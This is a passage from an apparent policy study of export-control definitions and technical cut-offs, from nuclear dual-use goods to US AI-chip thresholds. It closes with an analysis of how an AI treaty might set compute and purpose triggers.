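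In 1985 an American company agreed to sell India a hot isostatic press, a machine that makes materials denser by applying even pressure from all sides. Such presses can make carbon parts for missiles. Exporters needed a licence for presses with a chamber at least 5 inches wide and for controls "specially designed" for such presses. In January 1987 the company replaced the planned 18-inch press with a 4.9-inch one, and on the same day its president signed a letter promising that the accompanying equipment could handle a larger vessel. The company shipped the small press and its control panel in 1988 without a licence. Three years later its engineers connected the panel to a larger press from Switzerland.

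Prosecutors proved the panel's purpose from its design. The president had told engineers to base the panel on one for 20-inch presses. It had controllers for five heating zones, although the press had only two, and a switch that could turn off the other three controllers. The trial judge told the jury that a panel could be specially designed for a large press if that was one of its purposes, and the jury convicted.

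The defendants then produced minutes from a 1975 meeting of CoCom, the Western group that restricted strategic exports to communist countries. The American delegation said there that "specially designed" meant equipment used solely for a particular purpose, and that CoCom used the phrase when members had difficulty defining exactly what they wanted to embargo. The US government had given its allies a narrower reading than its prosecutors later gave the jury. The trial judge found the rule too vague to support a conviction and acquitted the defendants.

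The appeal court reversed that decision in 2004 and sent the case back for a ruling on whether to hold a new trial. According to the trade newsletter WTTL, the court accepted that the phrase could mean "capable of" rather than "exclusively for". ICOTT, an industry coalition, objected that companies would need many more licences. The phrase appeared more than 100 times in the 1988 control list, so its interpretation affected many items besides presses.

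### The 2013 catch-and-release test

The US government replaced its old definition in April 2013 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2013). Exporters had complained that the old definition covered simple parts with many uses, obsolete military items and products whose design intent was in dispute, according to a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance (2013). The new definition has two steps, which lawyers call "catch and release".

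The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for meeting the performance or function described in a control entry. It also catches any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed product. The second step releases some of these items, including screws, bolts, washers and springs, whatever they are attached to, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* sets out. It also releases a part with the same function and performance, and an equivalent form and fit, as one already in production for an unlisted product.

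These tests mostly depend on facts that an outsider can check, but other releases still depend on intent. They apply if the developer knew that a part would serve both listed and unlisted products, or designed it for general use. The exporter must prove this with documents from the time of development to show that the part is not controlled. Previously, intent helped the government show that an item was controlled.

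This change could produce a different result in a case like Lachman. The first step would catch a control panel for large presses, but the second could release it if the company had records showing that it developed the panel for both large presses and unlisted small ones. In Lachman, the jury could convict even if large presses were only one of the panel's several purposes.

The 2013 definition applies to the Commerce Department's list and to military goods, and did not replace EDP for nuclear exports. It would be hard to apply unchanged to the trigger list, because a release for parts that also serve ordinary plants would exempt many of the valves and pumps that nuclear suppliers want to control.

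### Chips "designed or marketed" for data centres

US chip controls use a purpose test to separate AI hardware from consumer electronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the main entry for advanced chips, which is based on performance figures. A note to the entry excludes less powerful chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, so a chip designed for gamers loses the exclusion if its manufacturer advertises it to server operators.

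The exclusion ends at 4,800 in total processing performance (TPP), a US measure of a chip's computing power. A consumer chip at or above this figure stays on the list, but its exporter can use a simpler procedure than a full licence application. For exports to China, the exporter notifies the Bureau of Industry and Security and waits up to 25 days to learn whether it needs a licence. The notification must include a data sheet or similar document showing whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres or consumers. These details come from the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). The bureau declined to publish a list of eligible chips because it also considers the buyer, the use and the volume.

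"Marketed" is easier to prove than "designed" because advertisements and product pages are public, whereas design records stay inside the company. But the seller chooses how to advertise a chip, and that choice does not limit what a buyer can do with it.

Gaming cards tested the wording immediately. Nvidia's RTX 4090 was on the list despite being a gaming card, because its TPP was roughly 5,300. Nvidia responded with a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, at about 4,700. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)* reported that the rules would not stop its sale there. The 4090D had to be a gaming card as well as slower, because a data-centre card with the same figures would still have been on the list.

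A buyer can still put gaming cards into servers and use them for AI. The cards are less convenient for large training runs because they have less memory and slower connections to each other, but the purpose test measures neither property. The bureau limited this risk by setting a performance ceiling on the exclusion, so a powerful enough chip counts as AI hardware whatever its maker calls it.

The chip entries were still in use in 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. In January that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed case-by-case review of some chips for China, which it defined by processing performance and memory bandwidth. For the most sensitive sales, US regulators have relied on technical figures more than on a chip's purpose.

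### A purpose test in an AI treaty

A treaty could apply to any facility "especially designed or prepared" to train frontier AI models. Building plans, equipment orders and contracts with an AI developer would help inspectors judge what the owner intended, much as similar evidence would for an enrichment plant.

A site built to train models can also run finished models for customers, and its owner can switch between the two uses without replacing the chips. A company could truthfully describe a new site as a place to serve customers, then start training there a year later. Treaty drafters could follow the nuclear suppliers' approach to centrifuges for stable isotopes and cover every site with the relevant capability, whatever its stated purpose.

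Purpose is harder to establish for a training run than for a building, because the developer controls the evidence, which consists of code, data and internal plans. The developer could call a run an experiment, or divide it into several projects and combine the results later. The meaning of "frontier" also changes as models improve. A narrower purpose would be easier to judge, and California's law already includes one, since a model must be designed for general output to count as a foundation model. Export guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security applies a related test to people who know that their support may assist AI training for Chinese companies. That test depends on what a supplier knows about a customer, so it belongs with catch-all controls.

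The main argument for a purpose test is that it still works when technology changes. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, a trigger of 10^26 operations no longer covers it, but a rule about runs designed to produce such models still does. Drafters would not have to predict the next type of chip or training method. The treaty phrase "especially designed or prepared" has not changed since 1968, although the committee has revised the equipment list many times.

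However, a purpose test encourages relabelling, and governments would be applying it to their own companies. Nuclear suppliers usually apply it to exports to other countries, and even they disagreed about valves. A government that wanted its leading developer to stay ahead would have a strong reason to accept a harmless description of a new data centre. Inspectors could challenge that description only if they had access to the company's plans, which would be among its most valuable secrets.

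A compute figure is therefore the better main trigger, with a purpose test for facilities and runs below it. The treaty could list the evidence inspectors may use, such as network design, power supply and the customer's identity. It could also put the burden of proof on the operator, as the 2013 US definition does for exporters who claim a release. An operator just under the figure would then have to produce records from the planning stage showing that the site had another purpose.

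## Technical cut-offs for dual-use goods and how commerce overtakes them

### Iraq and the 1992 list

A lathe made for general engineering is not "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, even if its buyer uses it to make centrifuge parts. IAEA inspectors saw the consequences in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Although Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted safeguards, it had been running a secret uranium enrichment programme, equipped partly with machine tools, high-strength steel and other industrial goods from foreign companies.

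The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) gives this episode as one reason for its dual-use list. The group's official history, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), refers to a treaty party that acquired unlisted dual-use items and used them to build items on the trigger list, but it does not name Iraq. The second reason was a recommendation by a committee at the treaty's 1990 review conference that governments coordinate export controls on weapons-relevant goods outside Article III.2, such as tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

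The group had been inactive since 1978. In Warsaw in 1992, it decided to add a second part, containing the dual-use list, to its guidelines.

A supplier government should refuse to sell a listed item if the buyer would use it for nuclear explosives or in a fuel-cycle plant outside safeguards, or if the risk of diversion is unacceptable. Before approving any other sale, it obtains a statement of how and where the buyer will use the item, and a promise not to use it for explosives or in an unsafeguarded plant. It also considers whether the item suits the stated use. When a government refuses a sale, it notifies the others, and they agree to consult it before approving a similar one, so a buyer cannot simply try the next country.

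### How suppliers choose a cut-off

Unlike the trigger list, which gives examples, the dual-use list is meant to be definitive. According to the NSG's history, the dual-use list should cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable". A significant item could make a real difference to a weapons programme. The history does not define "controllable", but a licensing system can hardly control a product that thousands of firms make and sell worldwide.

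Drafters therefore need to know the lowest performance that would help a weapons programme and the highest performance that ordinary industry commonly uses. Suppose these are 100 and 60 on an invented scale. A cut-off of 80 would then catch everything the programme needs and very little else. A cut-off of 70 would also catch poorer equipment that a programme might make do with, while a cut-off of 90 would spare a few more exporters.

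If ordinary goods later reach 120, a single cut-off can no longer separate them from the goods the programme needs. A cut-off of 80 would catch much of the civil market. Raising it to 130 would exempt that market, but it would also exempt everything the programme needs.

Drafters can sometimes restore the gap between controlled and commercial goods by adding another property. Strong aluminium is common in aircraft, so a strength figure alone would cover much of the aircraft industry's supply. The aluminium entry applies to alloys capable of a strength of 460 megapascals or more, but only as tubes or solid cylinders over 75 millimetres across, which excludes sheet metal of any strength. The entry for maraging steel, a very strong alloy, also excludes pieces that measure 75 millimetres or less in every direction.

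A cut-off also needs a test that gives the same result in different countries. Wherever possible, the list refers to published industrial standards, and it adds its own instructions where a standard allows a choice.

Three entries on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list show what can happen after drafters set a cut-off. The cut-offs below come from the current list, in *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-related Dual-use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), and the changes come from the comparison table in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013).

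| Item | Main cut-offs, July 2023 | Change in the 2010–2013 review |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Positioning accuracy better than 6 micrometres for turning and milling, or 4 for grinding | None to the entry |
| Frequency changers | Output at 600 hertz or more, at least 40 volt-amperes, frequency held to better than 0.2 percent | Upper limit of 2,000 hertz removed; frequency control relaxed from 0.1 percent; distortion test dropped |
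| Carbon fibre | Specific modulus of 12.7 million metres or more, or specific tensile strength of 235,000 metres or more | None |

National governments make licensing decisions and the group has no secretariat, so it does not publish how many licences each entry generates. Growth in civil use is therefore easier to see than growth in licensing paperwork.

### Machine tools and the move to repeatability

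Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal into precise shapes. Positioning accuracy measures how far the tool may be from its programmed position, so a smaller number is better. An accuracy of six micrometres means the tool may be off by less than a tenth of the width of a typical human hair. Weapons programmes want precise parts, but so do makers of jet engines, moulds and medical implants.

The list also covers milling and grinding machines that can coordinate five or more axes at once, whatever their accuracy. These machines cut complicated curves without an operator repositioning the part. They were once specialised but are now common in aerospace and mould-making. The suppliers exempted some civil machines by description, including those that can make only gears, crankshafts or cutting tools. They also exempted large milling machines with an accuracy worse than 30 micrometres.

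Manufacturers can measure five machines of one model instead of testing every machine they sell. They average the results for each axis, and if the national authority accepts the average, it applies to the whole model. The machine and the measuring equipment must stay at the same temperature for 12 hours before the test, because metal expands as it warms. If an unlisted turning or milling model averages 8 micrometres or better, its builder should reaffirm the figure every 18 months. This lets officials monitor models just outside the cut-off without requiring a licence for each sale.

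The NSG has revised the machine-tool entry several times. An early note published by the IAEA clarified the item and its specifications, and the IAEA's *Note Verbale* (2006) amended the entries for milling and grinding. The review of 2010 to 2013 changed only the wording on related software. The NSG has kept positioning accuracy as the measure throughout, and the current list still uses the 1988 edition of the international test standard.

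The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom and covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, changed the measure to unidirectional positioning repeatability. This is the spread of results when a machine approaches the same point many times from the same direction. European and British controls on these goods also use repeatability, under the 2014 edition of the standard.

A machine that stops on average 8 micrometres too far, with a spread of 1 micrometre, has poor accuracy and good repeatability. Its controller can make it accurate by aiming 8 micrometres short, but cannot correct the spread, which comes mostly from the mechanics. The NSG's test includes any compensation that the seller exports with the machine, so the measured accuracy depends partly on what is in the shipment. Repeatability is closer to a permanent property of the machine.

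No fixed formula converts one measure into the other. Two machines with the same accuracy can differ in repeatability, so changing the measure adds some models to the control and removes others, even when drafters intend to keep it equally strict. European and British manufacturers now have to check a machine against both measures, since the NSG entry still applies to them.

### Frequency changers and software limits

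Factories also use frequency changers to run fans, pumps and cutting spindles at speeds that 50 or 60 hertz mains electricity would not give. Most of that equipment runs well below 600 hertz, but some high-speed spindles do not.

In 2013 the suppliers broadened the entry to cover changers that could operate only above 2,000 hertz and those that held their frequency to between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. They also removed the distortion test, which brought in changers with a rougher electrical output. They added a note that products sold as variable speed drives, power supplies or electronic test equipment might meet the figures, so an exporter could no longer rely on a product's name.

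The suppliers limited the entry's effect on finished goods. The entry covers a changer built into a vehicle or a machine tool only if the changer would still meet the figures once removed. Even then, officials consider whether it is the principal element of the purchase, judging by its quantity, value and technical importance.

Software creates a different problem, because a manufacturer can sell a drive capable of 1,000 hertz with software that holds it below 600. The hardware is the same as in the unrestricted version, and a code may be enough to remove the limit.

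The NSG deals with this in two ways. Under its note on the entry, the exporting government decides whether a changer meets the figures, "taking into account hardware and software constraints". Officials can therefore treat a limit the buyer could easily remove differently from one that depends on the components. The 2013 revision also added separate entries for software and encryption keys specially designed to release a changer's performance. If a government accepts that a locked changer falls below the cut-off, the changer can be exported without a licence under this entry, but the key to unlock it still needs one.

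This works only if the manufacturer keeps control of the key, which is much easier to copy or send abroad than a drive. The note also gives no test for how secure a lock must be, so two governments can reach different conclusions about the same product. Chip makers can also limit performance in software, so a list of AI hardware would need a rule for such limits.

### Carbon fibre and the controls around it

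Engineers value carbon fibre because it is strong and stiff for its weight. The dual-use list divides each property by the material's weight per unit of volume, giving a result in metres. The specific tensile strength of 235,000 metres means that, in uniform gravity, a fibre could hang 235 kilometres before breaking under its own weight. Specific modulus is the same calculation for stiffness. A light, strong material suits aircraft wings and wind turbine blades as well as fast-spinning rotors.

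Ordinary grades of carbon fibre can meet the stiffness cut-off of 12.7 million metres. A typical grade has a stiffness of 230 gigapascals and a density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre. Dividing its stiffness by its weight per cubic metre gives about 13 million metres. A fibre is controlled if it meets either the stiffness or the strength cut-off, so this grade is on the list even if its strength falls short.

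Carbon fibre stiff enough to meet the cut-off was already on sale when the suppliers drew up their list, whereas civil machine tools reached their cut-off only afterwards. Aircraft and wind-turbine makers now buy far more carbon fibre than the specialised users of the early 1990s did, so the same cut-off covers a much larger trade.

In 2013 and 2023, the suppliers left the fibre figures unchanged and adjusted the entries for products and machinery closer to a centrifuge. One of these entries covers tubes made from controlled fibre. In 2023 they raised its maximum inside diameter from 400 to 650 millimetres, which brought more tubes under control, and added a maximum wall thickness of 12 millimetres, which released others. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) says the diameter had to match the trigger list's centrifuge entry, where the earlier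 review had raised the maximum to 650 millimetres.

That correction took about ten years. In 2013 the suppliers changed the figure for machines that wind fibre into tubes, but not the figure for the tubes themselves. The United States later made the same change, from 400 to 650 millimetres, in its entries for metal-forming machines and rotor-making equipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates CCL Changes Based on Nuclear Supplier Group Commitments*. When drafters repeat a figure across several entries, they need to revise all of them together to keep the list consistent.

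### The review of 2010 to 2013

The NSG began a full review of its trigger list and dual-use list in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2010. The review was meant to keep pace with "advances in technology, market trends and security challenges", according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Public Statement* (2013). Technical experts from member governments worked through the entries for three years. The group adopted 28 amendments at its Prague meeting in June 2013, which brought the total across both lists to 54.

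Some amendments changed only a number. The suppliers lowered the strength cut-off for maraging steel from 2,050 to 1,950 megapascals and the power cut-off for copper vapour lasers from 40 to 30 watts. Both changes brought more goods under control.

Other revisions changed what officials measure. The old entry for coordinate measuring machines, which check the dimensions of finished parts, was based on error along one axis at a time. The new entry is based on error in three dimensions for machines with three or more axes. For a length of 400 millimetres, the old limit was 1.65 micrometres and the new one is 2.2. These limits apply to different kinds of error, so the higher number does not by itself show whether the control became stricter.

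In one entry, the suppliers replaced a numerical rule with a list of specific isotopes suitable for making neutron sources. The old rule covered radioactive materials that emit alpha particles and have a half-life of at least 10 days but less than 200 years. The suppliers also added rhenium, a dense metal, in certain shapes, and deleted an entry for ammonia converters used in making heavy water.

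Market trends partly prompted the 2013 review, but most of its changes to the figures tightened controls rather than releasing goods that had become common. By 2023, exporters had some relief because approval to export a listed machine also covered the minimum software needed to run it and corrections of defects, provided these did not improve its performance.

After the review, the group set up a permanent Technical Experts Group, which meets when a policy committee asks it to. The committee can ask whether any technical parameters have become obsolete, but no figure expires or comes up for review on a fixed date.

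Member countries then have to update their national laws. The United States adopted the 2013 changes in 2014, when the European Union had not yet done so, according to King's College London's *US adopts updated NSG control list* (2014). Until it did, the same product could need a licence in one member country but not in another.

The current edition of the dual-use list, from July 2023, changed only three entries: composite tubes, catalysts for heavy water and tritium, and cryogenic distillation columns. The group published a reason beside each change, which it had not done in its 2013 comparison table. Recorded reasons make it easier for later officials to tell whether a cut-off still serves its purpose.

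### Harmless trade and the missing part

Exporters complain that old cut-offs make sellers of ordinary machine tools classify each model, collect statements from customers and wait for a decision, though nearly all of their buyers are harmless. Competitors in countries with looser rules can deliver sooner. The burden is greatest for small firms, which have few staff to handle the work. The NSG held workshops with industry in 2019 and 2024, partly to hear from smaller companies about changing business practices.

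According to the group's history, restrictions are the exception, since members have refused listed items to few treaty parties and almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This addresses a complaint about lost sales better than one about delay, because a company has to apply before it learns that the government has no objection.

Officials have a stronger argument in the Iraqi case, which is that a product common in world trade can still be the one thing a particular programme cannot make for itself. Evans also counts delaying illegitimate programmes and raising their costs among the purposes of export controls, so a control can be worth having even if a determined buyer eventually gets round it.

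British rules on machine tools go further than the NSG's. A schedule titled *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology* lists machine tools with a positioning accuracy of 30 micrometres or better that the main dual-use entries leave out. This limit is five times looser than the NSG's figure for turning and milling, and it covers some quite ordinary workshop equipment.

The strength of the officials' argument depends on who else sells the product. The NSG has 48 members, including China, Germany, Japan and the United States, so a buyer of advanced machine tools has limited choice outside it. When many non-members make a product, a licence requirement mostly moves the sale to them. Officials also need time to read the applications. If they approve thousands of routine sales without much scrutiny, they may also approve a dangerous one.

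Suppose a weapons programme places 10 orders a year above a cut-off and civil industry places 990, so one application in 100 is dangerous. If civil industry improves its equipment and places 99,990 such orders, the share falls to one in 10,000. The programme's 10 orders are each as dangerous as before, but officials have a hundred times as many applications to read.

A fixed cut-off generally becomes less precise when ordinary civil goods begin to exceed it, even if goods above it are as dangerous as before. Carbon fibre shows that growing sales of goods already above the cut-off can have the same effect. Raising the cut-off would reduce the number of licence applications, but it would also decontrol any goods between the old and new values that a weapons programme could use. A trigger of 10^26 operations would lose precision in this way if ordinary companies began to train models of that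 size, and the number of companies doing so would not by itself show that such models had become safe.

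## Performance thresholds for computers and AI chips

### From named machines to a single figure

Ordinary computers passed their performance thresholds much faster than machine tools did. Until the mid-1980s the United States required approval for almost every computer sold to a communist country, because weapon designers and codebreakers used fast computers and only a few firms made them. Then factories around the world began producing personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department dropped the requirement for models such as the IBM PC-XT. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, traces how officials tried to keep control of more powerful computers.

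The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, controlled exports together from 1984. At first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest models by name. They did not publish the terms, so manufacturers found the decisions arbitrary. In 1991 the governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They measured performance with a formula called composite theoretical performance, which CoCom had adopted the year before. The formula combines the speed of a machine's processors with the length of the numbers they handle, so an official can calculate the result from the specifications without running a program.

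By early 1993, desktop workstations were passing the limit of 195 MTOPS. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics, an employee challenged him to raise it.

The limit rose almost a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress. The table's figures from 1996 to 2002 are for countries such as China and Russia, and its last three figures are in weighted teraflops (WT), a later unit.

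| Date | Limit | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | US–Japan agreement to replace the list of named machines |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Export promotion; Washington had sought 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Study of which computers governments could still control |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | Industry forecast of eight-processor machines at 26,000 |
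| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Further growth in computer performance |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Industry forecast of 32-processor servers near that level |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | New formula agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement |
| 2011 | 1.5 WT | Wassenaar decision of December 2009 |
| 2016 | 12.5 WT | Wassenaar decision of 2015 |

### The two-bound test

Goodman and colleagues wanted a method for choosing the threshold that other people could repeat. They began with three conditions for having a control at all. An important military task must require a powerful computer, a country of concern must be able to use one for that task, and governments must be able to keep that country from getting one.

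The lower bound is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot keep from those countries, either because dealers sell it everywhere or because the countries can build it themselves. Small machines sold in large numbers through many dealers are hard to track, and so are machines that a buyer can upgrade without the maker's help. The study assumed that a successful model was beyond control two years after its launch, which put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. It projected that the bound would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

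To find the upper bound, they asked engineers for the smallest machine that could do each job. Many jobs needed less than the lower bound, so export controls could no longer prevent them. Of the rest, one group of research tasks, including radar image processing, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. A group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore cover both groups without requiring licences for computers that anyone could get.

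Nuclear weapons were one of the original reasons for the controls, but the study found that a state could already use computers the controls could not reach to design a weapon that would explode. This was not true of more advanced designs. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes a Department of Energy study from the same year, which found that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on testing. A new nuclear state making simple weapons could manage with personal computers.

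### When the bounds cross

The lower bound was forecast to pass 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. Governments would then have to give up on the research tasks at that level, and the upper bound would move to the next group of tasks, at 10,000. A threshold would still be possible between about 7,500 and 10,000. Once the lower bound passed 10,000, officials would need to find important tasks that required even more computing.

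A performance threshold has to be higher than the performance of computers that the countries of concern could get anyway, or it burdens sellers without benefit. It also has to be low enough to cover the computers needed for the tasks it is meant to prevent, or it protects nothing. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, no figure works. The two bounds move toward each other over time, because faster hardware raises the lower one and better programs reduce the computing that a given task needs, which brings down the upper one. The study recommended reviewing both at least once a year. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already described fixed supercomputer thresholds as obsolete and suggested indexing them.

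Clusters of ordinary computers raised the lower bound further. By 1999 people had linked readily available computers into systems of about 70,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). The limit of 28,000 MTOPS applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could assemble more than twice that performance from machines that needed no licence.

The upper bound had also fallen below the threshold for most purposes by the end of 2001. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that they had based that figure on the market and on what they could control, not on military uses.

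### The auditors' criticisms and the replies

In 1998 GAO criticised the evidence for the 1996 limits. The Stanford study had not shown with data that computers at its lower bound were impossible to control, and the number of units at which it considered a model too common to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level the study considered controllable. The government had asked for the study to assess what countries of concern would do with the computers, but nobody had done so. The study's principal author said the government did not have the information.

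The Commerce Department replied that the old policy was "a relic of the Cold War". It argued that fast computers alone would not improve a country's weapons industry, and that it made little sense in a global market to ask, as GAO had, whether foreign firms sold equivalent machines. GAO asked for the research behind these claims and received only the Stanford study. GAO also testified in 2000 that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the two terms officials used to justify raising the limit.

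Congress had required the president to justify each increase in the limit by reporting on foreign supply, all potential military uses and the effect on national security. A government-sponsored study had identified 172 military uses for computers at or below the new limit, but the August 2000 justification covered 22 of them. The Commerce and Defense departments said they were already reviewing the problem but gave GAO no documents showing this.

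The 2002 rise in the threshold depended on a forecast that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making them. Demand was also small. In 2001 exporters applied for only 16 licences for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and officials approved 15. Commerce insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department conceded some gaps but argued that they did not matter, because clusters had made fast computers impossible to control.

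GAO was right about the forecast, but its positions on clusters were hard to reconcile. In 2000 it called the controls ineffective because buyers could build clusters. In 2002 it objected that a higher limit would give countries of concern better machines than the clusters they could build. Both claims can be true, since clusters were harder to run and a Defense Department analysis had found them inferior to single large machines. The lower bound therefore depended on the task, which a single MTOPS figure could not reflect.

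### Why the first measure was abandoned

MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock rate. It largely ignored how quickly a computer fetched data from memory and how well its processors communicated, so two machines with the same rating could differ greatly in usefulness. A group of officials, academics and industry representatives found in 1997 that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The rating was also hard to apply to clusters. The Commerce Department said in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the law.

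Wassenaar members agreed in December 2005 to replace MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, and the United States adopted the new measure in April 2006 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). Adjusted peak performance is the sum of the 64-bit floating-point operations each processor can perform per second, weighted by 0.9 for vector processors, which handle many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. It is expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second. The United States removed the last references to MTOPS from its export rules in November 2007 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007).

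The new formula suited scientific simulation, which needs long, precise numbers, but the problems with setting a limit remained. The limit rose repeatedly, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the official justification did not meet all of Congress's requirements.

AI developers mostly train models with shorter numbers, usually 16 or 8 bits long. Adjusted peak performance does not count operations on these numbers, so a chip could be excellent for AI and still have a low rating. The United States therefore needed another measure when it decided to restrict AI computing.

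### The October 2022 limits and the chips made to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) introduced controls on exports of advanced chips to China, citing China's progress in supercomputing and its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The controls covered the chips used to build clusters, which avoided the main weakness of the old limits on whole machines.

A chip was on the list if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a product of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

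Nvidia then made the A800 for China. It was an A100 with the connection between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, which took it off the list without reducing its processing speed. The H800 was a similar variant of the faster H100. Slower connections make it harder to use thousands of chips on one model, but engineers can partly work around this. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

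The bureau closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the connection test, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* explains, and formally defined the speed measure. According to Export Compliance Daily, the bureau acted because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

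### Total processing performance and performance density

The bureau named the new measure total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same.

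A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer replace one powerful chip with several smaller ones. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only the parts of the chip made with modern transistor designs. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 19.

A chip is now in the stricter category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 7.5, so it is in that category even though its TPP is below 4,800. A second category covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A designer can still get below the density thresholds by spreading the same performance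 over a larger area, but larger chips cost more to make.

The table applies these rules to data-centre chips, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Connection speed | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | Listed | Listed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | Not listed | Listed |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19 | 400 GB/s | Not listed | Listed |
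| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | Not listed | Not listed |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 change. Its TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 limit and its density was below 3.2, so it avoided both parts of the second category. Nvidia also made a slower gaming card for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP just below 4,800. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at training, but it had faster memory, which matters when a finished model answers users. TPP, like MTOPS before it, does not measure memory.

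The US government responded in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and connection speeds. In July it said it would grant licences.

### Licensing in 2026

In 2026, the 2023 cut-offs still determined which chips needed a licence for China. Until that January, officials presumed that they would refuse applications for the most powerful data-centre chips. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is eligible for this review because it has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the B200's TPP of about 36,000 is too high. Exporters also have to show that the sales will not reduce supply to American customers.

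The United States left the licensing threshold at 4,800 and added a second one, more than four times as high, for deciding whether approval is possible. This keeps officials informed about sales they may be willing to allow. In the 1990s, by contrast, when the MTOPS limit rose, officials usually stopped reviewing sales below the new limit.

### Finding the two bounds for a compute trigger

For a treaty, the lower bound would be the largest training run that a developer could hide from inspectors. Governments can estimate this from chip sales, smuggling cases and electricity use. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days perform about 3.4 × 10^24 operations. Reaching 10^26 in the same time takes about 29,000 H100s, which are much harder to buy and power unnoticed. The estimate would have to include rented chips and gaming cards, and someone would have to update it as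 hardware improved.

The upper bound would be the smallest amount of computing that could produce a model with the abilities the treaty is meant to control. This is much harder to measure. In 1995 an engineer who had already designed an aircraft could name the smallest computer that would do the job. AI developers know how much computing they used for a model, but not how little would have been enough. For an ability that no model yet has, they have no example to work from. Governments would also have to agree on which abilities matter. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that even the 1995 figures for the upper bound were weak, because they reflected what engineers were used to rather than what the tasks required.

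Treaty drafters are therefore likely to set a figure from the lower bound, as US officials did with computers, and hope that the dangerous models lie above it. If better training methods bring those models below the lower bound, a ban on large runs will no longer prevent them. A duty to report large runs could still be worthwhile, because governments would learn who is building the most capable models. Goodman and colleagues similarly thought that the lowest threshold they considered could at least prompt officials to look more closely at individual sales.

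## Catch-all controls on goods below the cut-offs

### From an ordinary order to a refusal

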